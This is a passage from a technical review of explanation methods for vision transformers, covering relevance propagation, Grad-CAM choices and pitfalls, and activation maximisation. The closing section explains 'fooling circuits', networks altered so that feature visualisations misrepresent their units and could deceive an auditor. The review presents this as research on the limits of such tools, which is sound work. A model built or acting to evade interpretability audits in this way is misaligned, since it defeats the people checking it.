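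Their second objection is to the equal split. Suppose a network multiplies three inputs, 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If it computes (2 × 3) × 4, the last factor receives half the relevance, and the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they are 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same, and setting any one input to zero removes the full 24 either way. In two small digit classifiers with linear attention, which allows either grouping because it has no softmax, the two groupings gave AttnLRP maps that correlated at only 0.79 with the same weights. Standard attention cannot be regrouped like this because the softmax is applied between the two products, but models such as EfficientViT use linear attention, so their maps depend partly on the order of multiplication.

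Agreement with leave-one-out is a limited standard, though, because leave-one-out misses evidence that appears twice. The results of You et al. support this. They also removed tokens cumulatively, once starting from the most relevant and once from the least relevant, and compared the two curves. On IMDB, the gap between the curves was 6.75 for CP-LRP and 6.36 for AttnLRP, but only 3.14 for the leave-one-out ranking. Long reviews repeat their verdict, so a method that spreads relevance over all the repetitions will disagree with leave-one-out and still rank the words better. On SST, where there is less room for repetition, the gap was 0.78 for leave-one-out and 0.79 and 0.83 for the two relevance methods.

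In the cumulative test on BERT, CP-LRP does slightly better on one dataset and AttnLRP slightly better on the other, while AttnLRP does clearly better in the similar test on Llama 2. For a new language model, it is sensible to compute both, which takes two backward passes. If they disagree about particular words, removing those words together and measuring the change in the score can settle the disagreement.

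## Grad-CAM and whether a token keeps its place in the image

Relevance propagation and gradient saliency carry scores back to the input, whereas Grad-CAM stops at a layer inside the network and treats each position there as standing for a region of the image. On a ViT, the user must choose a layer and which of its outputs to use. The map is meaningful only if a token deep in the network still describes the patch it started from.

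### Why averaging suits a pooled score

Let $A_k(p)$ be the value of channel $k$ at cell $p$ of a feature map with $Z$ cells, and $S_c$ the class score. Grad-CAM computes one weight per channel, then the map:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_p\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(p)},\qquad L_c(p)=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k\alpha_k^c A_k(p)\Big).$$

ResNet-50 ends with the global average pooling and linear layer that class activation maps require, so the gradient of a class score with respect to a channel is the same in every cell, and averaging it loses no information.

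If the network does something more complicated between the chosen layer and the score, the gradient can differ from cell to cell, and averaging discards those differences. This already happens in AlexNet because of its fully connected layers. It also happens in a ViT because the class token attends to some patches more than others.

### Running it on a ViT

To produce a map from a ViT, the program runs the model on the image, stores one tensor from one block, and backpropagates the class score to that tensor. The program then applies the Grad-CAM formula with tokens in place of cells, drops the class token's value, arranges the remaining 196 values in a 14 × 14 grid, and enlarges the grid to the size of the image.

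In a convolutional network, the last feature map is the obvious tensor to store. A ViT block has several candidates, and *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six.

| Tensor | Size in ViT-B/16 | What serves as a channel |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised input to attention | 197 × 768 | An entry of the token's vector |
| Attention weights | 197 × 197 for each of 12 heads | A head |
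| Output of each head | 197 × 64 for each of 12 heads | An entry of the head's output |
| Normalised input to the feed-forward layer | 197 × 768 | An entry of the token's vector |
| Output of the feed-forward layer | 197 × 768 | An entry of the token's vector |
| Residual stream after the block | 197 × 768 | An entry of the token's vector |

With attention weights, programs usually keep only the class token's row, which shows how strongly it attends to each patch.

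The channel weights can also come from different tokens. Averaging the gradient over the 196 patch tokens is closest to the original formula. Some programs instead take the gradient at the class token and apply it to the patch tokens.

If the tensor has separate heads, the result can depend on whether negatives are removed before or after the heads are added. Suppose two heads give a patch 3 and −2. Adding them and then removing negatives gives 1, while removing negatives first gives 3 and discards the second head's evidence against the class.

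Mistakes in the reshaping are hard to see. A program that drops the last token instead of the class token still gets 196 numbers, but it draws the map one patch too far to the right. Distilled versions of DeiT have a second token that matches no patch, so the program has to drop both that token and the class token. Most programs also rescale the map to run from 0 to 1, which makes a map with almost no signal look as vivid as any other. Printing the largest value before rescaling shows whether the signal is that weak.

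### Where the gradient reaches the patches

In a class-token ViT, the final patch tokens do not affect the score. The patches last affect it through attention in the final block, so the score's gradient with respect to the patches is exactly zero at the last four tensors in the table. The gradient is generally non-zero at the normalised input to attention, which supplies the keys and values for the class token's attention, and at the class token's row of attention weights.

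For this reason, the usual target is the normalised input to the last block, which is the standard ViT setting in the popular pytorch-grad-cam library. In ViT-B/16, the tokens have already been through eleven rounds of attention when they reach that block. Wall and colleagues write that this tensor reflects no relationships between patches because it comes before attention, which is true only in the first block.

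The residual stream just before this normalisation also receives a gradient, but it is a worse choice for Grad-CAM. Layer normalisation removes the overall size of a token's vector, as the (3, 1, 2) example showed. Multiplying a patch's gradient by its own activations and summing over the 768 entries therefore gives practically zero. The patch's brightness in the Grad-CAM map comes from applying other patches' gradients to its activations.

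At the end of the last block, the patch tokens have no influence on the score, but Grad-CAM can still avoid a blank map by taking the channel weights from the class token. The class token's gradient at that point is roughly the direction the classifier uses to measure the class, so multiplying it by a patch token's vector estimates how the classifier would score that token in the class token's place. A bright cell in the map may therefore belong to a token that had no effect on the prediction.

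### Four patches and two channels

Averaging the gradient removes information even at the usual target. Suppose an image has four patches, each with two channels at the normalised input to the last block, and, for simplicity, that the class token does not attend to itself. The class token's match with a patch is 1.95 times channel 2, so a patch with a 1 in that channel gets seven times the attention of a patch with a 0. Attention copies evidence from each patch equal to 2 × channel 1 − channel 2. The class score is the attention-weighted average of this evidence, 4.1.

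| Patch | Channels 1, 2 | Attention | Evidence | Gradients for channels 1, 2 | Grad-CAM | Attention × evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3, 1 | 0.7 | 5 | 1.40, 0.53 | 1.25 | 3.5 |
| Top right | 3, 0 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.20, 0.27 | 1.50 | 0.6 |
| Bottom left | 1, 0 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.20, −0.51 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| Bottom right | −1, 0 | 0.1 | −2 | 0.20, −1.29 | 0 | −0.2 |

The gradients average 0.5 for channel 1 and −0.25 for channel 2, so the top left patch gets 0.5 × 3 − 0.25 × 1 = 1.25. The top right patch gets 1.5 and is the brightest, although the top left patch contributed almost six times as much to the score.

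The averages are simply the coefficients 2 and −1 divided by the number of patches, and they would be the same for any pattern of attention. Let $a_p$ be the attention to patch $p$, $v_p$ its evidence, and $w_k$ and $m_k$ the coefficients of channel $k$ in the evidence and in the match. Then

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial A_k(p)}=a_p w_k+a_p\,(v_p-S)\,m_k .$$

Summed over all patches, the first term equals $w_k$ because the attention weights sum to one, and the second equals zero because $S$ is the weighted average of the $v_p$. The same cancellation happens in every head of a real model, except for a remainder that depends on how much the class token attends to itself. The attention pattern can still affect the channel weights indirectly, by changing the class token's vector and therefore the gradient from the classifier.

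Grad-CAM at its usual target therefore mostly shows which patch tokens contain the kind of content the heads copy as evidence for the class, and shows much less about which patches the heads copied it from. Multiplying each gradient by its own activation, without averaging, gives 4.73, 0.60, 0.20 and −0.20, which puts the top left patch first. Strictly, this is gradient times input at a hidden layer rather than Grad-CAM.

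### What 175 papers left unstated

Readers of published heat maps often can't tell which of these choices the authors made. In April 2026, Wall and colleagues searched for papers published since 2021 that mention both Grad-CAM and ViTs. They kept about 550 from the NeurIPS proceedings, the journal IEEE Access and an open archive of computer-vision conferences. Of these, 175 applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to an image Transformer, and Wall and colleagues recorded how each paper supported that use.

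| Support for using Grad-CAM on the model | Papers |
|---|---|
| Cites only work on convolutional networks | 101 |
| Explains an adaptation to ViTs or names the one it follows | 26 |
| Cites an adaptation without stating that it used it | 18 |
| Cites only the pytorch-grad-cam code | 17 |
| Cites nothing | 13 |

Of the 26 papers in the best category, 13 present their own adaptation and 13 follow one of those. At least eight of the 13 original adaptations are incompletely described, so counting all 26 papers in the best category is generous. Five do not identify the exact tensor, five do not specify how they combined heads, tokens or channels, three are unclear about the class token, and two are vague about which score they differentiated. In one adaptation, for lung scans, the published formula adds up the weighted vectors of all the patches, which leaves one number per channel and no map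 to draw over the image.

To show how much the choices matter, Wall and colleagues computed maps for a single photograph of a terrier with ViT-B/16. For each block, they combined every tensor in their list with both kinds of channel weight and also mapped the raw attention, which gave 13 maps per block and 156 in total. Some maps highlight the dog, others highlight its surroundings, and a few look almost inverted. Middle blocks often gave more plausible maps than the last block. Researchers who try several settings could easily publish the map that looks right, and readers would have no way of knowing.

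The problem is more serious when a map is used as more than an illustration. Maps were a component of a larger method in 23 of the papers, for example to propose the outline of an object, and part of a quantitative analysis in 17. Chefer, Gur and Wolf compared their own method with a version of Grad-CAM that uses the class token's row in the last attention layer, which they described as the best way they had found to apply Grad-CAM. Outperforming that version doesn't show that a method outperforms other versions of Grad-CAM.

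The audit measures reporting and does not test whether any of the maps are faithful. Many of the 101 papers may have used a library's default settings. If so, naming the library, its version and the target layer would have been enough for others to repeat the work.

Of the 175 papers, 54 explain models that combine images and text, and these overlap with all of these groups. Their maps often come from cross-attention, in which the words supply the queries and the image tokens supply the keys and values. Inside such a block, only the normalised image tokens and the attention weights have an entry for each patch, because every later tensor has one entry per word.

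The map also depends on the word and the layer. Wall and colleagues found this using the caption "A dog on a white bed" with BLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches an image. In late layers, the maps for ordinary words faded out because the matching score comes from the text's class token. One workaround calculates each head's importance from that class token and applies it to the attention of the word "dog". The resulting map shows where "dog" attended in the heads that mattered, but this attention may not have affected the score.

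### Does a token at depth still stand for its patch?

Every map of patch tokens draws each token's value over the patch where that token began. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021), Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues tested whether this is justified. They measured the centred kernel alignment (CKA) between a token in the final block and the pixels at each patch position. CKA compares two sets of vectors computed from the same images, and is high when images that are close together in one set are also close together in the other.

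In ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/16, tokens from the interior of the image were most similar to their own patch, while tokens at the edge also resembled other edge patches. In ResNet-50, each cell of the last feature map was about equally similar to a broad area of the image. By this measure, the ViTs preserved location better than the convolutional network, although their architecture doesn't require it.

The residual stream helps explain this. Raghu and colleagues compared the size of each token's running vector with the size of what each layer added to it. In the second half of ViT-B/16, the additions to patch tokens were relatively small, so these tokens kept much of their earlier content to the end.

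A token's similarity to a patch's pixels still doesn't show that the token's evidence for the class came from that patch. The residual stream could preserve the patch's appearance while attention adds evidence from elsewhere. Other measurements in the same study make this plausible. In the highest layers examined, all heads attended across the whole image. The attention layers' output depended far less on the token's own patch than the residual stream did.

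Whether a token keeps its place also depends on how the model classifies. When Raghu and colleagues trained a ViT-B/32 to classify from the average of its patch tokens instead of a class token, the final tokens were much less tied to their own patches. A simple classifier trained on just one of these tokens did about as well as one trained on all of them pooled. This weakens the case for the altered ViT-B/16 described earlier. Its class activation map still adds up exactly to the score, but the tokens that contribute to the score are less likely to describe their own patches.

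Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, agree that tokens stay local through most of the network but dispute this for the last block. In layer 5 of ViT-B/16, they found a channel that was active on patches of gravel and inactive on the lizard standing on the gravel. A channel in the last layer responded to shopping carts, but its activity was nearly uniform across the image. They then ran two tests on ImageNet.

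| Test on ViT-B/16 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 84.20% |
| Class token isolated until the last block | 78.61% |
| Classifier applied to single final patch tokens, average over positions | 75.75% |
| The same, best position | 80.16% |

In the isolation test, the patch tokens attended only to one another for eleven blocks. The class token joined in the twelfth with a vector that was the same for every image, so it had only one round of attention to take in information about the image. The loss of 5.6 points may even overstate the class token's role in the earlier blocks, because the patch tokens also lost a token they normally attend to. In the other test, Ghiasi and colleagues applied the existing classifier to the patch tokens without retraining it.

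They conclude that the last block works like learned average pooling and leaves roughly the same information in every token. The accuracies support a weaker claim, that most final tokens contain the class in a form the classifier can use. Each token is a vector of 768 numbers, which can hold the class as well as information about the token's own patch.

The two papers conflict on one point. Raghu and colleagues found that single patch tokens from a class-token ViT give poor classification accuracy. But they trained new classifiers on ten images per class and mostly used models trained on JFT-300M, a much larger image collection. Either difference might explain the conflict.

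The two papers disagree about the output of the last block, but Grad-CAM usually targets that block's input, where both find that tokens are still largely local. This supports drawing the map over the patches, although a particular token may differ from the average. To check a bright cell, one can blur its patch in the input, rerun the model, and see whether the token still has a high value. If it does, most of its evidence probably came from other patches.

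### Background tokens with global information

Some tokens lose their place in the image. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) found that large ViTs use some patch tokens in plain background areas to store information about the whole image. The vectors for these tokens have unusually large norms. Simple classifiers predicted the image's class better from these tokens than from ordinary patch tokens, but predicted the tokens' positions less well.

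The solution was to train the models with a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any patch. The models stored the global information in the registers, and the large vectors disappeared from the background patches. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) achieves a similar effect in already trained models by moving the large activations into an extra, untrained token.

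A heat map can therefore be bright over an empty piece of sky because the token there influenced the score, even though the sky itself did not. Occlusion may give a different result, since covering the sky leaves the rest of the image intact and the model could use another background token for storage. Reading the map after layer normalisation limits the problem, because normalisation rescales every token to a similar size, whereas in the residual stream one very large vector can dominate the whole map. If the model has registers, the program must also drop them, along with the class token, before reshaping. For a ViT-B/16 with four registers, that means dropping five of the 201 tokens.

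### How the maps score on different Transformers

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, some of whom also worked on HiLRP, ran Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on eight image classifiers in *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026). Grad-CAM++ weights each cell's gradient separately instead of taking a plain average.

The table gives three measures. "Peak in box" is the share of 1,000 images on which the map's brightest point falls inside a box around the object. The boxes are so large that a random point scores 0.61. "Share on object" is the fraction of the map's total value inside the object's exact outline, where chance is 0.18. Sensitivity is how much the map changes when the image changes slightly, so lower is better. Each cell gives Grad-CAM first and Grad-CAM++ second.

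| Network | Kind | Peak in box | Share on object | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.58 / 0.51 | 0.27 / 0.19 |
| ViT-B/16 | Plain ViT | 0.93 / 0.49 | 0.56 / 0.44 | 1.94 / 17.18 |
| Swin-B | Windowed attention | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.51 / 0.50 | 0.20 / 0.21 |
| PVT-v2 | Attention to a shrunken grid | 0.84 / 0.88 | 0.43 / 0.42 | 0.18 / 0.17 |
| MaxViT-S | Local and global attention | 1.00 / 0.80 | 0.60 / 0.43 | 0.29 / 1.74 |
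| MobileViT-v2 | Convolution and attention | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.55 / 0.51 | 0.21 / 0.23 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | Linear attention | 0.70 / 0.44 | 0.39 / 0.28 | 1.19 / 1.17 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | Linear attention | 0.55 / 0.56 | 0.27 / 0.30 | 1.70 / 1.68 |

On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM finds the object nearly as well as it does on ResNet-50. This fits the evidence that tokens entering the last block are mostly local, but it doesn't show that the model used the highlighted patches. In an image of a dog, a map of which tokens contain dog-like content would also locate the dog well, regardless of where the class token attended.

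Only about half of the value in each map for Swin-B, MaxViT-S and MobileViT-v2 lies on the object, so their perfect scores are less impressive than they look. Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S end in a grid of 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. The square blocks in their maps come from enlarging that grid, not from Swin's attention windows, since PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S show them too.

Grad-CAM's sensitivity on ViT-B/16 depends heavily on the implementation. Nishankar and colleagues measured 1.94 with pytorch-grad-cam, but an average of 0.27 when they repeated the test on 100 images with their own short version. Both implementations read the normalised input to the last block.

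### Why Grad-CAM++ becomes unstable

Grad-CAM++ fares much worse on ViT-B/16. In the repeated test, its median sensitivity was 2.03, but on one image it reached 523, and on 12 of the 100 images the map was the same everywhere. The cause is a division. Grad-CAM++ multiplies each positive gradient by

$$\alpha_k(p)=\frac{Y''}{2Y''+Y'''\sum_q A_k(q)} ,$$

where $Y''$ and $Y'''$ are the second and third derivatives of an output $Y$ with respect to $A_k(p)$. If $Y$ were a pooled linear score, both derivatives would be zero, so the method takes $Y$ to be the exponential of the class score. When the score is locally linear with gradient $g$, this gives $Y''=Yg^2$ and $Y'''=Yg^3$, and the fraction simplifies to

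$$\alpha_k(p)=\frac{1}{2+g\sum_q A_k(q)} .$$

In ResNet-50, a ReLU removes all negative activations, so for a positive gradient the denominator is at least 2. Layer normalisation produces both positive and negative values, so a channel's sum can be negative. If $g$ is 0.02 and the sum is −101, the denominator is −0.02 and the coefficient is −50. If a slight change to the image then moves the sum to −99, the coefficient becomes +50.

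Nishankar and colleagues also blame a denominator close to zero. They argue that this happens under global attention because many terms of different sign cancel, whereas windowed attention involves only a few terms. This can't be quite right, because the sum runs over the activations at all positions with either kind of attention.

The size of the gradient is a better explanation. If a network averages its last feature map, the gradient in each cell is the classifier's weight divided by the number of cells. Multiplying this gradient by the channel's sum gives the weight times the channel's average activation, which should rarely come near −2. In a ViT, a patch that receives half of the class token's attention, instead of an equal share of 1/196, can have a gradient about 98 times as large, which makes a product of −2 much easier to reach.

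This would explain the stable results on Swin-B and PVT-v2, but probably not the results on MaxViT-S. That model has no class token, yet Grad-CAM++ gave constant maps on 78 of the 100 images. On a plain ViT, ordinary Grad-CAM scored better on every measure in the table.

### Linear attention

Ordinary Grad-CAM does worst on the two EfficientViT models, which use attention without a softmax. On the larger one, B2, it scores below chance for the peak and only slightly above chance for the share on the object. Nishankar and colleagues call these results a "collapse", but that is too strong a word for B1, where the share of 0.39 is more than twice the chance level.

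EfficientViT ends in a 7 by 7 feature map, just as Swin-B does, so a missing grid is not the reason. Nishankar and colleagues point out that EfficientViT's attention lets every position draw on the whole image, and they find that the strength of its final features varies less between positions as a result. Over 20 images, this variation was 29% of the mean strength, compared with 56% for Swin-B.

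Access to the whole image can't be enough to cause the problem, because ViT-B/16 has it too and Grad-CAM locates objects well there. Flat features are a more plausible cause. When the cells are nearly alike, small differences decide where the map peaks, and rescaling the map from 0 to 1 makes those differences look large. Nishankar and colleagues did not test this by changing the attention in an otherwise identical model, and both of their examples belong to one family, so some other part of EfficientViT's design may be the cause.

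## Activation maximisation on image transformers

Activation maximisation produces an image of what a unit responds to in general, whereas a Grad-CAM map covers one class in one picture. Activation maximisation needs only the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels, so it runs on any ViT. Whether the image is readable depends mostly on the choice of unit and on how the optimisation suppresses noise.

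### From random pixels to a picture

In the notation of Nguyen and colleagues, each step of the climb from random pixels computes

$$x_{t+1}=r(x_t)+\epsilon\,\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t},$$

where $a$ is the unit's activation, $\epsilon$ is the step size and $r$ is an operation that restrains the image, such as a slight blur. Alternatively, the program can leave out $r$ and subtract a penalty from the activation before taking the gradient.

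An image optimised without constraints usually ends as noise because tiny changes to many input numbers can add up to a large change in activation. Near any image, the activation is roughly linear in the 150,528 input numbers. Suppose the gradient with respect to each number averages 0.001 in absolute size. Changing every number by 0.05 in the direction that increases the activation then raises it by 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.05, or about 7.5, although the change is hard to see. Neighbouring pixels can have gradients of opposite sign, so the changes need not form a shape. Adversarial examples, which are real pictures altered slightly to change the predicted label, rely on the same sensitivity.

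| Restraint | What the program does | What this discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty (total variation) | Subtracts a small multiple of the differences between neighbouring pixels | Speckle, but also some genuine edges |
| Jitter | Shifts the image by up to 32 pixels before each step | Patterns that work only in one exact position |
| Colour shift | Randomly rescales the image and adds a random constant to each colour channel | Dependence on exact colours and contrast |
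| Added noise | Adds random noise that fades out over the run | Faint patterns that the noise drowns |
| Frequency limits | Boosts coarse structure or fixes the strength of each frequency | Excess fine texture |

Ghiasi and colleagues combined the first four for ViTs, using eight randomly altered copies of the image at each of 400 steps. Jitter is especially useful on a ViT. Shifts of up to 32 pixels cover every possible offset from a 16-pixel patch grid, so the optimised image can't depend on where the patch borders fall.

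The restraints also affect how the picture looks. For example, a smoothness penalty produces smooth shapes whatever the unit responds to, so smoothness in the picture is not evidence about the network.

### What counts as a channel in a ViT

On a convolutional network, the program maximises a channel's total or average over the feature map. The nearest equivalent in a ViT is one coordinate of the patch vectors, summed over all patches. Ghiasi and colleagues maximise

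$$\sum_k\Big[\sum_p A_{\ell,i}\big(p;\tau_k(x)\big)-\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}\big(\tau_k(x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\tau_k(x)$ is the $k$-th altered copy of the image, $A_{\ell,i}(p)$ is coordinate $i$ at patch $p$ in layer $\ell$, and TV is the total variation. The layer applies the same weights to every token, as a convolution does at every position.

Maximising a unit's activation summed over patches favours repeated patterns. A pattern that fills fifty patches scores roughly fifty times as much as the same pattern in one patch, so an image tiled with eyes doesn't show that the unit responds to groups of eyes. Convolutional networks have the same problem. Nguyen and colleagues show images for CaffeNet's "bell pepper" output with several pieces of pepper scattered across them.

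Ghiasi and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on which coordinates they maximised. In ViT-B/16, the keys, queries and values have 768 coordinates per token, and maximising one of these produced high-frequency patterns that looked much the same in early and deep layers. Maximising one of the feed-forward layer's 3,072 coordinates, after the GELU, produced interpretable images. In ViT-B/32, these images progressed from edges and textures in early layers to parts of objects and then whole objects, as in convolutional networks. Ghiasi and colleagues applied the method to 38 models, including DeiT, Swin and PiT.

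Ghiasi and colleagues hypothesise, in effect, that features are in superposition in the 768 coordinates, while the wider feed-forward layer has room to keep them apart. Pictures for the inputs to the attention layers were roughly readable in early layers and became unreadable in deeper ones, which fits this explanation if deeper layers hold more features. However, the components differ in more than width. Keys and queries affect the model only through their products, so their individual coordinates may be arbitrary, whereas GELU acts on each feed-forward coordinate separately. A direct test would be to train models that differ only in the width of the feed-forward layer. Ghiasi and colleagues also judged readability by eye, without a score.

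The synthetic pictures for ViTs had more detailed backgrounds than those for convolutional networks, so they measured how well each kind of network uses the background. When they masked out the object's bounding box, ViT-B/16 had the right class among its top five guesses on 31.6% of images, compared with 18.7% for ResNet-50. When only the object was visible, the figures were 95.6% and 89.7%. They conclude that ViTs make better use of backgrounds, but ViTs also tolerate masks better than ordinary ResNets do, which could explain part of both gaps.

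### Features for morbidity and music

Ghiasi and colleagues also applied the method to ViTs from CLIP, a system that learns to match images with their captions. The resulting pictures showed abstract categories more often, and single objects or common backgrounds less often. For one unit in layer 10, the synthetic picture resembled skulls and tombstones, while the ImageNet photographs that activated it most included bloody weapons, zombies and skeletons. For another, the synthetic picture showed a disco ball, and the photographs showed loudspeakers, a record player and a performer. The researchers call these categories morbidity and music, and found no such features in ViTs trained only to classify.

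The real photographs are essential to these interpretations. Another CLIP unit responded most strongly to photographs showing many copies of the same thing, whatever it was. Its synthetic image, a crowd of people, would on its own have suggested a crowd detector. A feature for repetition is useful for modelling captions, which contain plurals and phrases such as "a pile of". Still, the unit names are the researchers' interpretations of a few strongly activating images. One could test the "morbidity" label by measuring how well the unit separates new pictures of cemeteries and skeletons from new pictures of cheerful scenes.

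### Fixing the frequencies

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) examined why the usual restraints fail on recent networks. An image is a sum of waves, each with a magnitude and a phase. The magnitudes determine how much coarse and fine texture the image contains, and the phases determine where the waves line up to form edges and shapes. The standard method, from Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), adjusts both and boosts the low frequencies. Without this boost, plain gradient ascent on the waves takes the same path as gradient ascent on pixels, apart from the step size.

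When Fel and colleagues used the standard method on all 1,000 class scores of a ViT, the pictures had far more high-frequency content than ImageNet photographs. They had not seen this in older networks such as VGG, and suspect that the boost is too weak for very deep models. Their method, MACO (magnitude constrained optimisation), sets

$$x=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r\,e^{i\varphi}\big),$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns waves back into pixels, $r$ holds the average magnitudes of real images and $\varphi$ holds the phases. The program optimises only the phases, so the picture cannot contain more fine texture than an average photograph. It needs just two random alterations, cropping and noise, where the standard method used ten.

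They then gave the pictures to six other classifiers, all convolutional. Their average accuracy on pictures made from the ViT was 64% for MACO and 40% for the standard method. On pictures made from a ResNet, it was 91% and 38%. MACO's advantage holds for both kinds of network but is smaller for the ViT, possibly because a convolutional classifier is more likely to recognise what another convolutional network responds to.

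Making the pictures look natural lowers the scores they reach. On FlexiViT, a ViT that accepts several patch sizes, MACO's pictures reached an average class score of about 5. Removing the random crops raised the score to 8, and removing the noise as well raised it to nearly 12, but the pictures became less like real images. A readable picture is therefore only the strongest input found among images that people can recognise, and it may misrepresent a unit that responds to fine texture.

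*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) applied the same procedure to three convolutional networks and ViT-B/16. All four models produced red and black spots for "ladybug" and orange and black wings for "monarch butterfly". The ViT's images were more diffuse, which Zhu and Cangelosi attribute to global attention, though they also note that ViT-B/16 is far larger than the other models. The comparison is purely visual, and the networks differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of attention.

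For hidden layers, Zhu and Cangelosi sum one of the 768 coordinates of the ViT's hidden states over all tokens. These hidden states are usually the residual stream, whereas Ghiasi and colleagues found readable features in the wide feed-forward layer. The abstract patterns in Zhu and Cangelosi's pictures may therefore come as much from the choice of coordinates as from the Transformer.

### Matching real images instead of maximising

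In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) replace maximisation with distribution matching. They choose real images that strongly activate the unit, or images of the class when explaining a class score, and record the distributions of activations in several layers. They then optimise a synthetic image until its activations have similar distributions.

For each channel, the program sorts the activations of both images and compares values of equal rank. If the synthetic image has activations of 0, 5 and 1 in three cells, and the real image has 2, 0 and 3, the program pairs 0 with 0, 1 with 2 and 5 with 3. The mean squared difference is (0 + 1 + 4)/3 = 1.67. The comparison ignores position, but it penalises an image that repeats a pattern everywhere because that image has too many high values.

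The table shows how often classifiers recognised the intended class in images generated to maximise a class score. The last column gives CLIP's accuracy on real photographs that the network had classified correctly.

| Network explained | Recognised by the same network: standard / MACO / VITAL | Recognised by CLIP: standard / MACO / VITAL | CLIP on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21% / 29% / 100% | 7% / 13% / 67% | 69% |
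| ConvNeXt | 60% / 66% / 100% | 3% / 7% / 64% | 66% |
| ViT-L/16 | 25% / 44% / 100% | 2% / 4% / 68% | 65% |
| ViT-L/32 | 17% / 25% / 90% | 10% / 18% / 56% | 66% |

The low figures for the older methods are surprising, since these methods maximise the score they are supposed to represent. One likely reason is that raising one class's score can raise others even more. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of "hartebeest" and "impala", two similar antelopes. The older methods fail on ResNet-50 about as badly as on the ViTs, so attention can't be the main cause.

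The figures for MACO are also much lower than Fel and colleagues' own tests would suggest. The two studies used different models, image sizes and judges, and each team compared its own method with baselines it had to set up itself. Ranking the methods would require an independent comparison.

VITAL's pictures are recognisable partly because the method takes its targets from real images of the class. Features that often occur with the class can therefore enter the picture even if the score doesn't depend on them. For hidden units, Görgün and colleagues reduce this problem by weighting activations with relevance propagation. They leave the use of AttnLRP on ViTs to future work.

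In a user study, 58 participants rated VITAL's pictures well above MACO's. For hidden units, though, they judged how closely each picture matched the real images that activated the unit most, and VITAL uses such images as its target. These ratings show that the optimisation worked, but not that people learned anything from the pictures beyond what the real images had already shown them.

### Can people predict what the unit will do?

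A stricter test is whether the pictures help someone predict a unit's behaviour on new images. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this on Inception-V1, a convolutional network. Participants saw nine pictures for a channel, then two copies of a new photograph, each with a square covering a different region. They had to choose the copy that would excite the channel more, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

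Participants were right about 67% of the time when shown synthetic pictures, and about 66% when shown real photographs that strongly activate the channel. Those shown no examples were right 60% of the time, and always choosing the copy with more of its main object visible gave about 63%. A mixture of real and synthetic pictures did no better than either alone. The researchers, who knew the task well, scored only slightly higher than the crowd workers.

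The covered squares test whether people know which part of an image matters. This should favour synthetic pictures, which are supposed to isolate what excites the unit. In an earlier study by the same group, participants chose which of two different photographs would excite the unit more, and real examples helped them more than synthetic ones. Synthetic pictures can therefore add information, but the evidence gives no reason to replace real examples with them.

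Fel and colleagues ran a similar test with 174 participants and included a ViT. With MACO's pictures, the log-odds of a correct choice were 0.92 higher than without pictures, or 0.69 higher when a mask hid the less important parts of each picture. A gain of 0.92 would raise someone's accuracy from 60% to 79%. The standard method gave no significant improvement. But no group saw real photographs, so the results don't establish whether MACO's pictures are better than this simplest alternative. The study also covered only class outputs, not the hidden units for which a visualisation is most needed.

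The ViT was the hardest of the three networks to predict. Fel and colleagues chose a statistical model in which the ViT is harder by the same amount for every group, including people who saw no pictures, so its pictures weren't necessarily worse. The test images may have been harder, or the ViT may depend on regions that people don't expect.

### Networks built to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a visualisation can be unrelated to what a unit does on real images. Their "fooling circuit" combines a unit $F$ that responds to feathers, a unit $D$ that responds to doughnuts and a small classifier $E$, which outputs 1 for natural images and 0 for synthetic ones. With a large constant $k$, one can write the new unit as

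$$A=\mathrm{ReLU}(D-kE)+\mathrm{ReLU}\big(F-k(1-E)\big).$$

Suppose $k$ is 100, $D$ is 7 and $F$ is 3. On a natural image, the first term is zero and $A$ equals 3, the feather response. During activation maximisation, the second term is zero and $A$ equals 7, the doughnut response. The visualisation therefore shows doughnuts, although the unit doesn't respond to them in photographs. The classifier can easily tell the two kinds of input apart because the optimisation starts from noise and never reaches anything like a photograph. When Geirhos and colleagues manipulated every output of Inception-V1 this way, its accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

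Another construction, which needs no classifier, adds to each unit a term that stays at zero for natural images and switches on only at the much higher activations that synthetic images produce. In one layer of a ResNet-50, this made the visualisations of all 512 units nearly identical without changing the model's accuracy. This technique could deceive an auditor who relies on visualisations of someone else's model.

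Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered Inception-V1, since ordinary networks aren't built to deceive. They compared the activations from a class visualisation with those from real images. In the first two thirds of the layers, the visualisation was hardly more similar to images of its own class than to images of unrelated classes, and the similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference in early layers is harmless, since a drawing of a cat can have unusual textures. But the mismatch is harder to dismiss in the middle layers, which supposedly detect complex patterns and parts of objects.

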